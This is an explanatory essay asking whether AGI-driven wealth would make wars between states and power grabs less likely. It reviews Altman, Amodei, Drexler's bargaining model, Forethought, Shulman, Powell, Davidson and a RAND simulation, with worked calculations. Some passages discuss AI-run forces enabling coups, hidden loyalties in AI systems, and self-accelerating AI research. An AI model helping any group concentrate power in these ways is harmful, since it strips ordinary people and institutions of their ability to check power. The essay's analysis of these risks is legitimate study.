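# Would AI-driven abundance make conflict and power grabs after AGI less likely?

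## What the question asks, and what the optimists have claimed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the work people can do, including scientific research and, with robots, physical labour. Several of the people building it expect it to make the world enormously rich, and some technologists conclude that nations and factions would then have much less to fight over. Others think it would make it easier than ever for one country to dominate the rest, or for a small group to take over a country. Both views could be right, because abundance may give people less reason to seize power even if AI makes seizing it easier.

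Definitions of AGI vary slightly. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* (2026) describes it as AI that can perform most human cognitive tasks, which excludes robotics. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, finds the term imprecise in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and perhaps design them. For questions about wealth and war, the two terms are nearly interchangeable.

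Abundance means output per person many times today's, with most goods and services cheap. Fast growth could produce this within decades. With a steady population, output per person doubles in 35 years if the economy grows at 2% a year, and in about seven years at 10%. After 25 years, it is nearly eleven times as large at 10% growth and about 95 times as large at 20%.

A country can meet this definition whoever owns the output. Electricity works this way in rich countries, where nearly everyone can afford it but very few people own a power station. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also compared AI to electricity. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman says intelligence will be a utility* (2026), he foresees people buying intelligence "from us on a meter", and also wants it to be too cheap to meter. OpenAI sometimes uses "abundance" more narrowly. In *Building abundant intelligence*, Friar uses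 it to mean intelligence that keeps getting more capable and more affordable, which would be a cause of general wealth rather than the wealth itself.

### Three things "conflict" can mean

In this debate, "conflict" can mean a war between states, a power grab inside a state, or a slow loss of influence by ordinary people without any fighting. Abundance could make some of these more likely and others less likely.

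Optimists argue that abundance would make war less likely because countries would have less to gain from conquest. If a country can make almost anything cheaply at home, a neighbour's oilfield is worth little compared with what an invasion would destroy. But the same output would pay for bigger armies, and governments also fight out of fear or for status, motives that cheap goods would not obviously remove.

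In a power grab, a person or small group takes control of a state, or of the world, by illegitimate means. Abundance may weaken the motive, since a general who already lives as well as a president has less to gain materially. A would-be dictator today also needs soldiers, police and clerks who will obey, and some of them will refuse. But Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI-run forces would remove this limit.

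Ordinary people can also lose influence without anyone attacking them. If machines do nearly all the work, output rises, but nobody needs workers' cooperation any more. As automation makes society richer, it then also takes away more of people's influence, unless something else protects that influence.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. Amodei describes a world like Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several blocs have powerful AI, none can conquer the others, and each represses its own population, which has no such AI to defend itself with. Someone who counted only wars between states might consider that world a success.

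### Altman and the bigger pie

Altman first made his case in March 2021, in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title extends to the whole economy the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The essay opens with an often forgotten warning that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" and that most people will end up worse off if public policy does not adapt. Because Altman did not expect the gains to be shared automatically, he proposed taxing companies and land, where he expects most of the value to be, and distributing the proceeds. Karpf, in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, complained that nobody had properly stress-tested the plan.

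Altman's most direct remark about war came in 2024, when he warned that if the world builds too little infrastructure, AI will stay scarce, serve mainly the rich and become something "that wars get fought over" (Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). He proposed making computing power cheap, which takes a lot of energy and chips. His warning concerns a shortage of AI, not of goods in general. Even if scarce AI would cause wars, plentiful AI might not prevent them, because wars have other causes.

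One reason Altman expects plenty is that AI is getting cheaper. *Three Observations* (2025) estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. If that rate held, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. But Altman concedes in the same post that while health and prosperity improve on average over the long run, greater equality "does not seem technologically determined", a passage Futurism's *A Warning?* highlighted. He thought the balance between capital and labour could easily go wrong, and floated the idea of a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use for everyone on Earth.

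A few months later, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", his best-known statement of the hopeful view. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) quotes his central prediction that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Altman argues that these two have been the main limits on human progress, so with both in abundance people could in theory have anything else, though he adds a condition in brackets, "and good governance". The mechanism is a loop in which robots run the supply chain that builds more robots, which build more chip factories and datacentres. He also asks that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

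The blogger Zvi challenged that last phrase in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), asking why, given history, anyone would expect the holders of such power to spread it voluntarily. Zvi shares some of the optimism and thinks a very rich world would probably choose to treat its less fortunate well, but worries that nothing would force its elite to do so.

In 2026 Altman has often talked about who will hold power. In March, Fortune (2026) reported him repeating a line he had seen online, that people spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and must now quickly learn to manage abundance. In April OpenAI published policy ideas ranging from shorter working weeks to a Public Wealth Fund, which To Vima describes as a direct share in AI-driven growth for every American citizen. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) called the package a cover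 for "regulatory nihilism". Later that month Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, said a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way would be much better than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, promised to work towards "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and warned that a good outcome "will not happen automatically". By August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman was saying publicly that a few companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a voice.

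So Altman's position is much more conditional than "AI will make us rich and therefore peaceful", but it blurs together access to AI, a share of the income, and control over the datacentres. A citizen who rents a superb AI from one company and receives a yearly dividend from a wealth fund has access and income but no control over the datacentre. Whoever does control it could cut off the service, and perhaps the dividend too. Altman's concrete proposals deal mostly with access and income. He gives much less detail on control, where he offers principles, such as making key decisions about AI democratically, and supports an international body that could slow development.

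An older remark by Altman complicates any simple version of the abundance argument. In a talk at Google, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Winding Path of Progress*, he said that people are "basically insensitive to the absolute quality of our lives" but extremely sensitive to how they are doing relative to their neighbours. He concluded that a democracy needs everyone's life to improve every year. If he is right, social peace depends more on how steady and widely shared growth is than on how rich a country eventually becomes.

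### The accelerationists

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible with few restraints, make the boldest version of the claim. Its best-known statement is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen treats growth as the source of nearly everything good, and blames stagnation for internal fighting and zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side can gain only what another loses. In an economy that never grows, a group that wants 5% more has to take it from somebody else. If the economy grows by 10% a year, every group can have 5% more, so there should be less political conflict over scarce resources.

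This is a serious argument about domestic politics. It is weaker on war, and Andreessen does not really claim otherwise. He also wants America and its allies to be technologically strong, because technology underlies military strength and the world is dangerous. He would have little reason to want this if growth were about to remove the danger. The argument also depends on growth continuing. By Andreessen's own logic, a society that became very rich and then stopped growing would go back to fighting over how to divide its wealth.

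A more recent text in a similar spirit, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that everyone can share the coming abundance, just as earlier technological advances spread prosperity, health and freedom to more people. It also rejects the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", because hoping for a benevolent absolute power has gone badly in the past. That point is sensible, but it means the optimistic outcome depends on many people having control of the technology as well as on wealth.

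### What Amodei wrote about peace

In the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* on peace and governance, Amodei supposes that disease, poverty and inequality have fallen sharply. He says this would not necessarily mean that the major causes of suffering are gone, because "humans are still a threat to each other". People often cite him for the view that AI-made wealth will itself bring peace, but the essay does not support that view.

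He accepts that economic development has tended to lead to democracy and peace, but calls this "a very loose trend" and gives examples of people who trusted it too much. At the start of the twentieth century, many thought war was behind them. In the 1990s, Francis Fukuyama announced the final triumph of liberal democracy. American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China as it grew richer, but it grew richer without liberalising. The China example is the most telling because it is close to a direct test of whether wealth leads a country to liberalise.

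Amodei sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace" in the way he expects it to improve health and reduce poverty. He reasons that conflict is adversarial, so AI can help both sides. A hostile government can use AI against its opponents, which a disease such as tuberculosis cannot do. He adds that AI looks likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are tools of autocrats.

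In this essay, peace depends on who leads. Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, through a coalition that combines military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits. Other countries would receive those benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy. This incentive works only if someone can withhold the benefits, so even here the effect of abundance depends on who holds power.

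In one passage, though, Amodei does expect a better quality of life to promote democracy, other things being equal, and says that historically it has "to at least some extent". His reasons are that people want more self-expression once their other needs are met, and that authoritarianism feeds on fear and resentment. But that passage is about politics within countries, and it assumes that democracies already control the most powerful AI. In a February 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO* (2026), he still held that the technology inherently favours economic growth but "may not inherently favor liberty".

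*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, focuses on AI's risks without lowering the economic forecast. In it, Amodei says sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible and credits the figure to his 2024 essay. That essay was more cautious, offering 20% as a "dream scenario" for developing countries, building on the roughly 10% that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century.

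Amodei expects that growth, but he also fears dictatorship. His list of those who might use AI to seize or entrench power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, but it also includes democratic governments and AI companies, though he admits that naming the companies is awkward for the CEO of one. He treats extreme wealth as a separate danger that would remain even if nobody used force. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to some $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had already passed that with roughly $700 billion. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions. A small group with that much money could in effect control government policy, and citizens whose work nobody needed would have little leverage to resist.

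Abundance also raises the stakes of power grabs, since a source of trillions of dollars a year is worth more to whoever captures it. Amodei makes a similar point about regulation in the essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he describes AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. His follow-up, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and that neither governments nor companies can safely have full charge of AI.

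### Two different claims

The optimists make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that abundance reduces conflict by itself, because people who are rich enough will stop fighting, whoever owns the machines. Andreessen comes closest to this claim, at least for politics within a country. The second is that abundance reduces conflict only if power is already spread widely enough that nobody can take everything. Altman is nearer to this second claim, given the conditions he repeatedly attaches. So is Amodei when it comes to politics within a country, but between countries he wants the democracies to be clearly ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's hope that superintelligence will not be too concentrated in any country.

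Suppose two countries each produce ten times today's output per person. In one, thousands of firms, towns and public bodies own the datacentres and robots, and courts can enforce limits on all of them. In the other, a single ministry or company runs everything and pays the population a generous allowance. If abundance alone makes power grabs unlikely, the risk should be about equally low in both countries. If it does so only where power is spread out, the second country is in danger however large the allowance, and the danger may have grown with its economy.

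## Why a much bigger pie could make rivals cooperate

The simpler of the optimists' two claims is that abundance makes people less inclined to fight, whoever owns the machines. The usual reason is diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of wealth is worth less to its owner than the one before. A family that would risk a great deal to keep its only house would have little reason to risk anything for another 400 if it already had 500. The engineer Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, applied this idea to rival powers in a 2018 talk and turned it into a small model in a 2024 essay, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

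### Drexler's model

Two actors, such as countries or companies, each hold half of a pie of size 1. As long as the pie stays that size, dividing it is a zero-sum game. Drexler assumes that value is logarithmic, so every doubling of an actor's holdings adds the same amount of value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He then lets the pie grow, 1.5-fold in one case and 1,000-fold in another.

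If the pie grows 1.5-fold, an actor that keeps its half has 0.75 times the original pie, and one that grabs 90% has 1.35 times. On a natural logarithmic scale, growth adds 0.4 to the value of the actor's holding and the grab would add another 0.6, so the division matters more than the growth. After 1,000-fold growth, half is 500 times the original pie and 90% is 900 times. Growth now adds 6.9, and the grab still adds only 0.6. An actor looking ahead from the start should therefore care mostly about making sure the growth happens. Drexler thinks this leaves rivals much more room to agree, even if they have different ideas of what is fair. He adds that grabbing invites resistance, and that a war could destroy far more than the grab would have won.

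The following illustration, which is not in Drexler's essay, uses his assumptions to calculate how likely a grab must be to succeed before it is worth attempting. Suppose an actor can either accept half of the enlarged pie or gamble on getting 90%, and a failed gamble wrecks the growth and returns the actor to its original 0.5. If p is the chance of success and G is the growth factor, the gamble is better when p × log(0.9G) + (1 − p) × log(0.5) exceeds log(0.5G), which simplifies to p > log(G) / log(1.8G). With 1.5-fold growth, the gamble is worth taking if its chance of success is above 41%. With 1,000-fold growth, the chance must be above 92%.

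So far this supports Drexler, but the result is different if the pie grows whatever happens and a loser still gets 10% of it. The actor then needs a 73% chance of success, whether the pie grows 1.5-fold or 1,000-fold. The logarithm of what an actor gets is the logarithm of its fraction of the pie plus the logarithm of the pie's size. The pie's size therefore adds the same amount to every outcome and cancels out when the actor compares them.

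| What the actor has if the gamble fails | Chance of success needed, 1.5-fold growth | Chance of success needed, 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Its original 0.5 | 41% | 92% |
| 10% of the new pie | 73% | 73% |
| A tenth of its original holding | 82% | 94% |

If value grows logarithmically with resources, abundance deters a power grab only when fighting puts the growth itself at risk. A long war between industrial powers would do that, but a quick coup that leaves the datacentres and factories running might not. In the bottom row of the table, the loser of a war keeps only a tenth of what it began with. Such a war is a bad bet even when there is little growth to lose, so abundance does less to deter war between countries that can already destroy each other.

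Drexler says his argument works only if people understand the prospects in advance, and the table suggests why. A fight could prevent the boom before it starts, but once robots are building more robots and a fight would no longer stop them, the actor's position is closer to the table's middle row, where the size of the pie makes no difference.

In a footnote, Drexler admits that logarithmic value doesn't match how people feel. Most people on $100,000 a year would much rather double that income than receive $200 million instead of $100 million, though the two gains are equal under the formula. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's starting position when they choose, and that his argument only works if rivals effectively face a single decision about the whole expansion. That condition is hard to meet, because even at 20% growth a year, the top of the range Amodei considers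 possible, a 1,000-fold expansion takes about 38 years. Rivals could revisit the decision in any of those years.

If people's interest in wealth does fade faster than the formula allows, the case for peace gets stronger in one way, because the winner's extra 400 units hardly matter. But losing hardly matters either, because a loser with 10% of the 1,000-fold pie has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. The decision will then depend on whatever else the actors care about, such as safety or status.

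### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Drexler's actors can count on getting half if they cooperate, whereas real rivals don't know what they will end up with, but this uncertainty may make cooperation easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that exist after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them. The same reasoning applies to a front-runner, for whom a guaranteed 80% of a huge pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. So the United States and China could in principle agree that whoever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They would need to agree before either has won, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign.

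They say the same about politics inside a country. Almost everyone in America might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain that power, those people will start to resist restrictions on it.

Some people who worry a great deal about power grabs also believe that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research group probably best known for warning that AI could help a small group seize a country, notably in its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They don't think this reason to cooperate is decisive. They say that decision-makers "might" care less about their share if they knew what was coming, and warn that the new wealth could end up in a few hands.

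Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument. In its example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. If value is logarithmic in resources, this gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Both should prefer any split that gives each side more than 1% of the total to the gamble.

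An even split suits both sides even when one is well ahead, as long as neither side's chance of winning is above about 92%. But the gains from agreeing shrink as the odds become more uneven. At even odds, both sides could get what they need to sign and still have 98% of the resources left to bargain over. That surplus is about 60% at odds of 90% to 10%, and about 9% at 99% to 1%. Suppose the odds are even today, but by next year one side or the other will be the 90% favourite. The surplus will then have fallen from 98% to 60%, so on average both sides lose by waiting. The side that is ahead has more reason to hold out, but its rival can offer it a larger share for signing early.

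Much of this result depends on how little the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the even-odds gamble would be worth 3,000 guaranteed units instead of 100, and a side with a better than 73% chance of winning would rather race than split evenly. (This is Drexler's middle row again.) The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no deal could satisfy both. But that would require extreme overconfidence. If each put its chance at 80%, each would settle for about 1,600.

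Forethought concedes that enforcement is the weak point, since a country that later finds it can take everything may break its promise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that wealth makes people more cautious. Economists measure caution about money with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic value, and American government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. At 1.4, the 73% threshold in the gamble rises to 81%. But the threshold is still the same for every size of pie, because a constant index means that people dislike losing a given percentage of their wealth equally, however rich they are. The argument is more convincing about survival. As people get richer, another car adds less to their lives while another decade of life remains worth having, so they spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. A leader who expects a very long and comfortable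 life has more to lose from a war that might end it.

### Shulman on bargaining during the boom

The researcher Carl Shulman discussed how such bargaining might go in two interviews in 2024. In the first, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Wiblin and Harris (2024) asked him about an economy in which machines do all the work and output doubles every few months. Shulman expects such an economy to make a sudden concentration of power possible. Anyone with influence today who can see this coming should want a deal that shares the gains and avoids what he calls a "negative-sum competition", a race that leaves the competitors worse off overall.

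Shulman's example is the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. American companies build the leading AI models, so Dutch influence could fade once those models no longer depend on Dutch help. Shulman thinks the Dutch should use their position now to get assurances, perhaps by treaty, that they will share in the benefits and that America won't claim the resources of the oceans and space for itself. He thinks they should also develop enough AI expertise to check that the American systems will behave as promised.

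He worries much less about poverty. If output rises a hundredfold and governments keep redistributing the same share as today, people will be around a hundred times richer even if nobody has a job. He expects voters in democracies to demand more. Someone who could earn $500,000 in wages but receive $100 million from the country's land and natural resources would have an obvious reason to vote for that payment. He is less confident about dictatorships, where rulers who no longer need soldiers or taxpayers would have fewer practical reasons to treat people decently.

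Wiblin suggested that people who had suddenly become rich would want more safety and might choose to slow things down. Shulman agreed that they might, but said the wish for safety can also speed up a race, because slowing down is frightening while a rival carries on. Wiblin and Harris say in their introduction that a country that holds back could face an economy 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large as its own. The growth that rivals could share can therefore also make them afraid of falling behind. Shulman thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers can agree to limit that fear.

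In the second interview, with 80,000 Hours, he explained why a deal is hard to make when one side is already ahead. The weaker side can't properly inspect the stronger side's AI for hidden loyalties, and the stronger side won't hand over the system that gives it bargaining power. He thinks the best outcome would be an international deal on the pace of progress, and the second best would be a race between large blocs with one well ahead. A close race between companies might be the worst.

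He gave a similar account of why democracies survive. Each faction follows the rules because it expects to do better than it would by breaking them, partly because the losers of an election don't expect the winners to treat them horribly. Abundance ought to help, since people who lose an election in a very rich country could still be very comfortable. But Shulman shares Amodei's worry that AI could replace the people who would refuse to take part in a coup, and he thinks this could happen within a single term of office. He compares it to a British prime minister who took office in 1800 still being in power today because the next election hasn't come round. He still thinks things will more likely than not turn out well.

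### Things that growth cannot multiply

Some goods are valuable only because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Growth can give everyone a car, but it can't give everyone an above-average car or put everyone in charge of the company. Hirsch compared the resulting competition to a crowd where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

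Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about relative position in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose $50,000, giving up half their potential income to be ahead. They cared much less about position when it came to holidays, and most preferred more time off even if others got still more. The question was hypothetical, the group was small and unusual, and about half took the higher income. Still, the result fits Altman's remark that people are far more sensitive to how they compare with their neighbours than to how well they live.

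If a failed attempt to take 90% of a pie that has grown 1,000-fold cancels the growth for both sides, an actor that cares only about its absolute wealth needs a 92% chance of success to justify the attempt. One that gives equal weight to its wealth and its share of the total needs 85%, so an ordinary amount of status-seeking weakens Drexler's argument surprisingly little. One that puts nine-tenths of the weight on its share needs only 54%. An actor that cares only about its share should gamble at any odds, because failure still leaves it with half of the total.

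Drexler replies that a huge increase in wealth can soften the competition for status to some degree. The rich could stay many times richer than everyone else while everyone lived very well. This seems right about ordinary status, and people can also compete in many different fields, so a mediocre earner may be an excellent gardener. But he concedes that the value some people place on "power over others remains problematic". A country has only one government, so rivals can't all run it, however abundant goods become. A ruler who wants obedience can have it only if other people obey. Abundance therefore does least to reduce the desire for power over others, which is the motive most likely to lead to a power grab.

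Drexler thinks much of the history of war stems from fighting over land and its resources, but that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have long since become causes in their own right. Even if competition for resources vanished, he writes, its effects "would persist indefinitely".

### Do richer societies fight less?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also appeal to history, saying that rising incomes seem to make war less likely and democracy more likely. On war, they cite *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argued that economic development removes much of the reason for conquest. A modern economy depends more on skills and finance than on land, and a rich country can usually buy raw materials more cheaply than it can seize and occupy the places that produce them. But Gartzke also argued that development makes countries better able to project military power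 when they disagree about policy. A rich country with little interest in taking a neighbour's farmland may still be well equipped to fight a distant government it dislikes. His argument therefore supports optimism about wars over resources much more than about wars over influence.

Coups are also much rarer in rich countries. John Londregan and Keith Poole found this in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), and also found that one coup tends to lead to another. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization* (1997), found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in the prices they used. They argued that countries become democratic for many reasons, and that the rich ones stay democratic. They did not find that growing richer turns dictatorships into democracies. If they are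 right, abundance might help protect existing democracies but do little for people living under a dictator when AGI arrives.

It is hard to tell whether wealth itself protects democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the political scientist Carles Boix, who in 2003 called the link between development and democracy "the strongest empirical generalization we have in comparative politics". But Sweden may be both richer and more democratic than Chad because of something in their histories that affected both wealth and democracy. *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared, controlled for fixed differences between countries, in effect comparing each country with itself over time. When it did so, the link disappeared. Countries that grew faster did not tend to democratize more.

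Boix answered in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), using data that reach back to the nineteenth century. In these data, the link between wealth and democracy survives the same adjustment, but it weakens as countries get richer, and further growth does little for democracy in developed countries. This weakens the case for extending the trend to AGI, since the countries leading in AI include some of the richest in the world. If Boix is right, America long ago passed the income levels at which most of the democratic benefit of wealth occurs.

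All of these studies also describe countries whose wealth came mostly from people's work, apart from a few such as the oil states. If wealth and stable democracy went together partly because governments needed those workers, the same income produced by machines would protect democracy less.

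## Why states might still fight or race for dominance

Governments that care only about wealth may still go to war over an AI boom, even if both would gain from sharing it. "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach a peaceful deal. War is destructive, so there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. For example, a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour could take about 80% of whatever they disagree about, and both would avoid the losses of war.

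He found two main reasons. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have an incentive to bluff. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the years before one state builds superintelligence. AI could easily make bluffing worse, since a country can't prove that it has a devastating cyberweapon without helping its rival defend against it.

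Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains when the inability to commit leads to war. Suppose one country is stronger today, but its rival will be stronger tomorrow. To keep the peace, the rival must promise the stronger country at least as much as that country could secure by fighting now. Once the rival is ahead, it may want to break that promise, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it will. The country that is stronger today can foresee this, so it fights now. Powell thinks the same problem lies behind wars over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Two claimants could avoid a war by tossing a coin for it, but the loser would have little reason to accept the result.

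An invented example, not taken from Fearon or Powell, illustrates how abundance affects this problem. Today's pie is 1 unit and tomorrow's will be 1,000. A war would destroy a fifth of tomorrow's pie, the winner would take the other 800 units, and the loser would keep 1. State A has a 50% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 20% chance tomorrow, because its rival, B, is growing stronger.

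If each additional unit is worth as much to A as the last, fighting now is worth about 400 units to A, so B must promise at least that much. But tomorrow fighting will be worth only about 160 units to A, so B could then give it only that much. If value is logarithmic, as Drexler assumed, A is much more afraid of ending up with 1 unit. It would accept about 28 units today, and tomorrow B could leave it with only about 4.

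With abundance, peace would therefore require B to give A only 28 units, less than 3% of the pie. But abundance doesn't make B's promise of that share credible, because B will still be able to cut it to 4 units. B also can't compensate A in advance, because A would need another 24 units and the whole world has only 1 unit today.

B has less reason to cheat, though. Cutting A's share from 28 units to 4 would make B only about 2.5% richer, whereas cutting it from 400 to 160 would make B 40% richer. If B cares mainly about wealth, a fairly small penalty for breaking its word might stop it, but the same penalty wouldn't stop a government that wanted to remove A as a rival.

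All of this depends on a large and rapid shift in power. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts of that kind are exceedingly rare. That is reassuring about ordinary growth, but AGI may produce such a shift.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson considered this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y(t) is a country's output at time t, Y0 is its starting output and k is a constant that determines how fast output grows.

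Suppose k is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40 (these figures are not Davidson's). At first they grow at about 6% and 4% a year. Their outputs reach 150 and 67 by year 10, and 600 and 100 by year 15. The smaller country is now two and a half times as rich as when it started, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 40% to 14%. Most of that drop comes in the last five years, and this is the sort of rapid shift that worried Powell. The equation can describe a phase at best, because it implies that the larger country's output would become infinite before year 17.

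Davidson argues that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without invading anyone or breaking any other international norm.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade heavily grow more like a single economy, so if America, with about 25% of world output, tried to grow alone, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull ahead. Davidson finds reaching that share plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America's to about 70%. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

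No country makes everything it needs. America would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. But if a break in trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third, a leading country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Once economies double every year or faster, a government might accept that loss.

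Davidson gives more weight to the spread of technology. Japan and China grew faster than America in the twentieth century partly by adopting methods invented elsewhere, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. Rivals can take apart a robot, hire or spy on its designers, or train their own AI on answers from the leader's model. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so American AI would probably earn the most by helping foreign workers, such as Germans, build robots in their own factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

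Even a successful bloc might worry about the precedent it had set. If 51 people out of 100 can join together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own country from splitting.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The government would have to block sales that would make its own country richer. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, although a group that had seized power in a coup might also try it. He remains unsure whether the technology would spread anyway, causing the attempt to fail.

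### The race for space

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that could collect most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

Even if a country could claim only a share of the solar system equal to its share of world output, expanding into space could make that share permanent. Davidson imagines America reaching 90% of world output through better technology. Other countries would catch up once America eventually ran out of things to invent, unless it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources. He leaves open whether the first country to expand could claim more than its share.

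The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but no country has yet been able to make a claim worth much. Sunlight in space could make everyone extremely rich, so if countries raced to capture it, they would be competing almost entirely for relative power.

### How much depends on AI improving itself

Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled this kind of competition in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it on. A gap in one can widen the others. For example, better AI spreads further through the economy, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn assumptions, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years.

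Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds, the two sides converged in about 20–24% of runs, and in 39–62% the income gap reached 100-fold within 20 years. In the rest, the model was unstable but the gap grew slowly, and the leader ended up about 30% richer on average.

These percentages depend heavily on whether a lead in AI is assumed to shrink as rivals copy it or to grow because better AI is better at building its successor. Sytsma represented this with a number drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where a positive value means that the lead reinforces itself. About 62% of draws were therefore positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive value, so roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. For anyone who expects copying to shrink the lead, the 5% is more relevant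 than the overall range. Sytsma stresses that the results are not forecasts, and that an enormous economic lead doesn't necessarily let a country coerce others.

The model also suggests why a follower might act early. Sytsma simulated a follower that tries to restrict the leader's computing power and supply chains once the leader is five times as rich. A medium-strength effort prevented about two-thirds of the 100-fold gaps when progress was not self-reinforcing, but only 6% when it was. A government that believed progress was self-reinforcing would want to act much earlier, when it would have less evidence that it needed to.

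Some evidence on self-reinforcing progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

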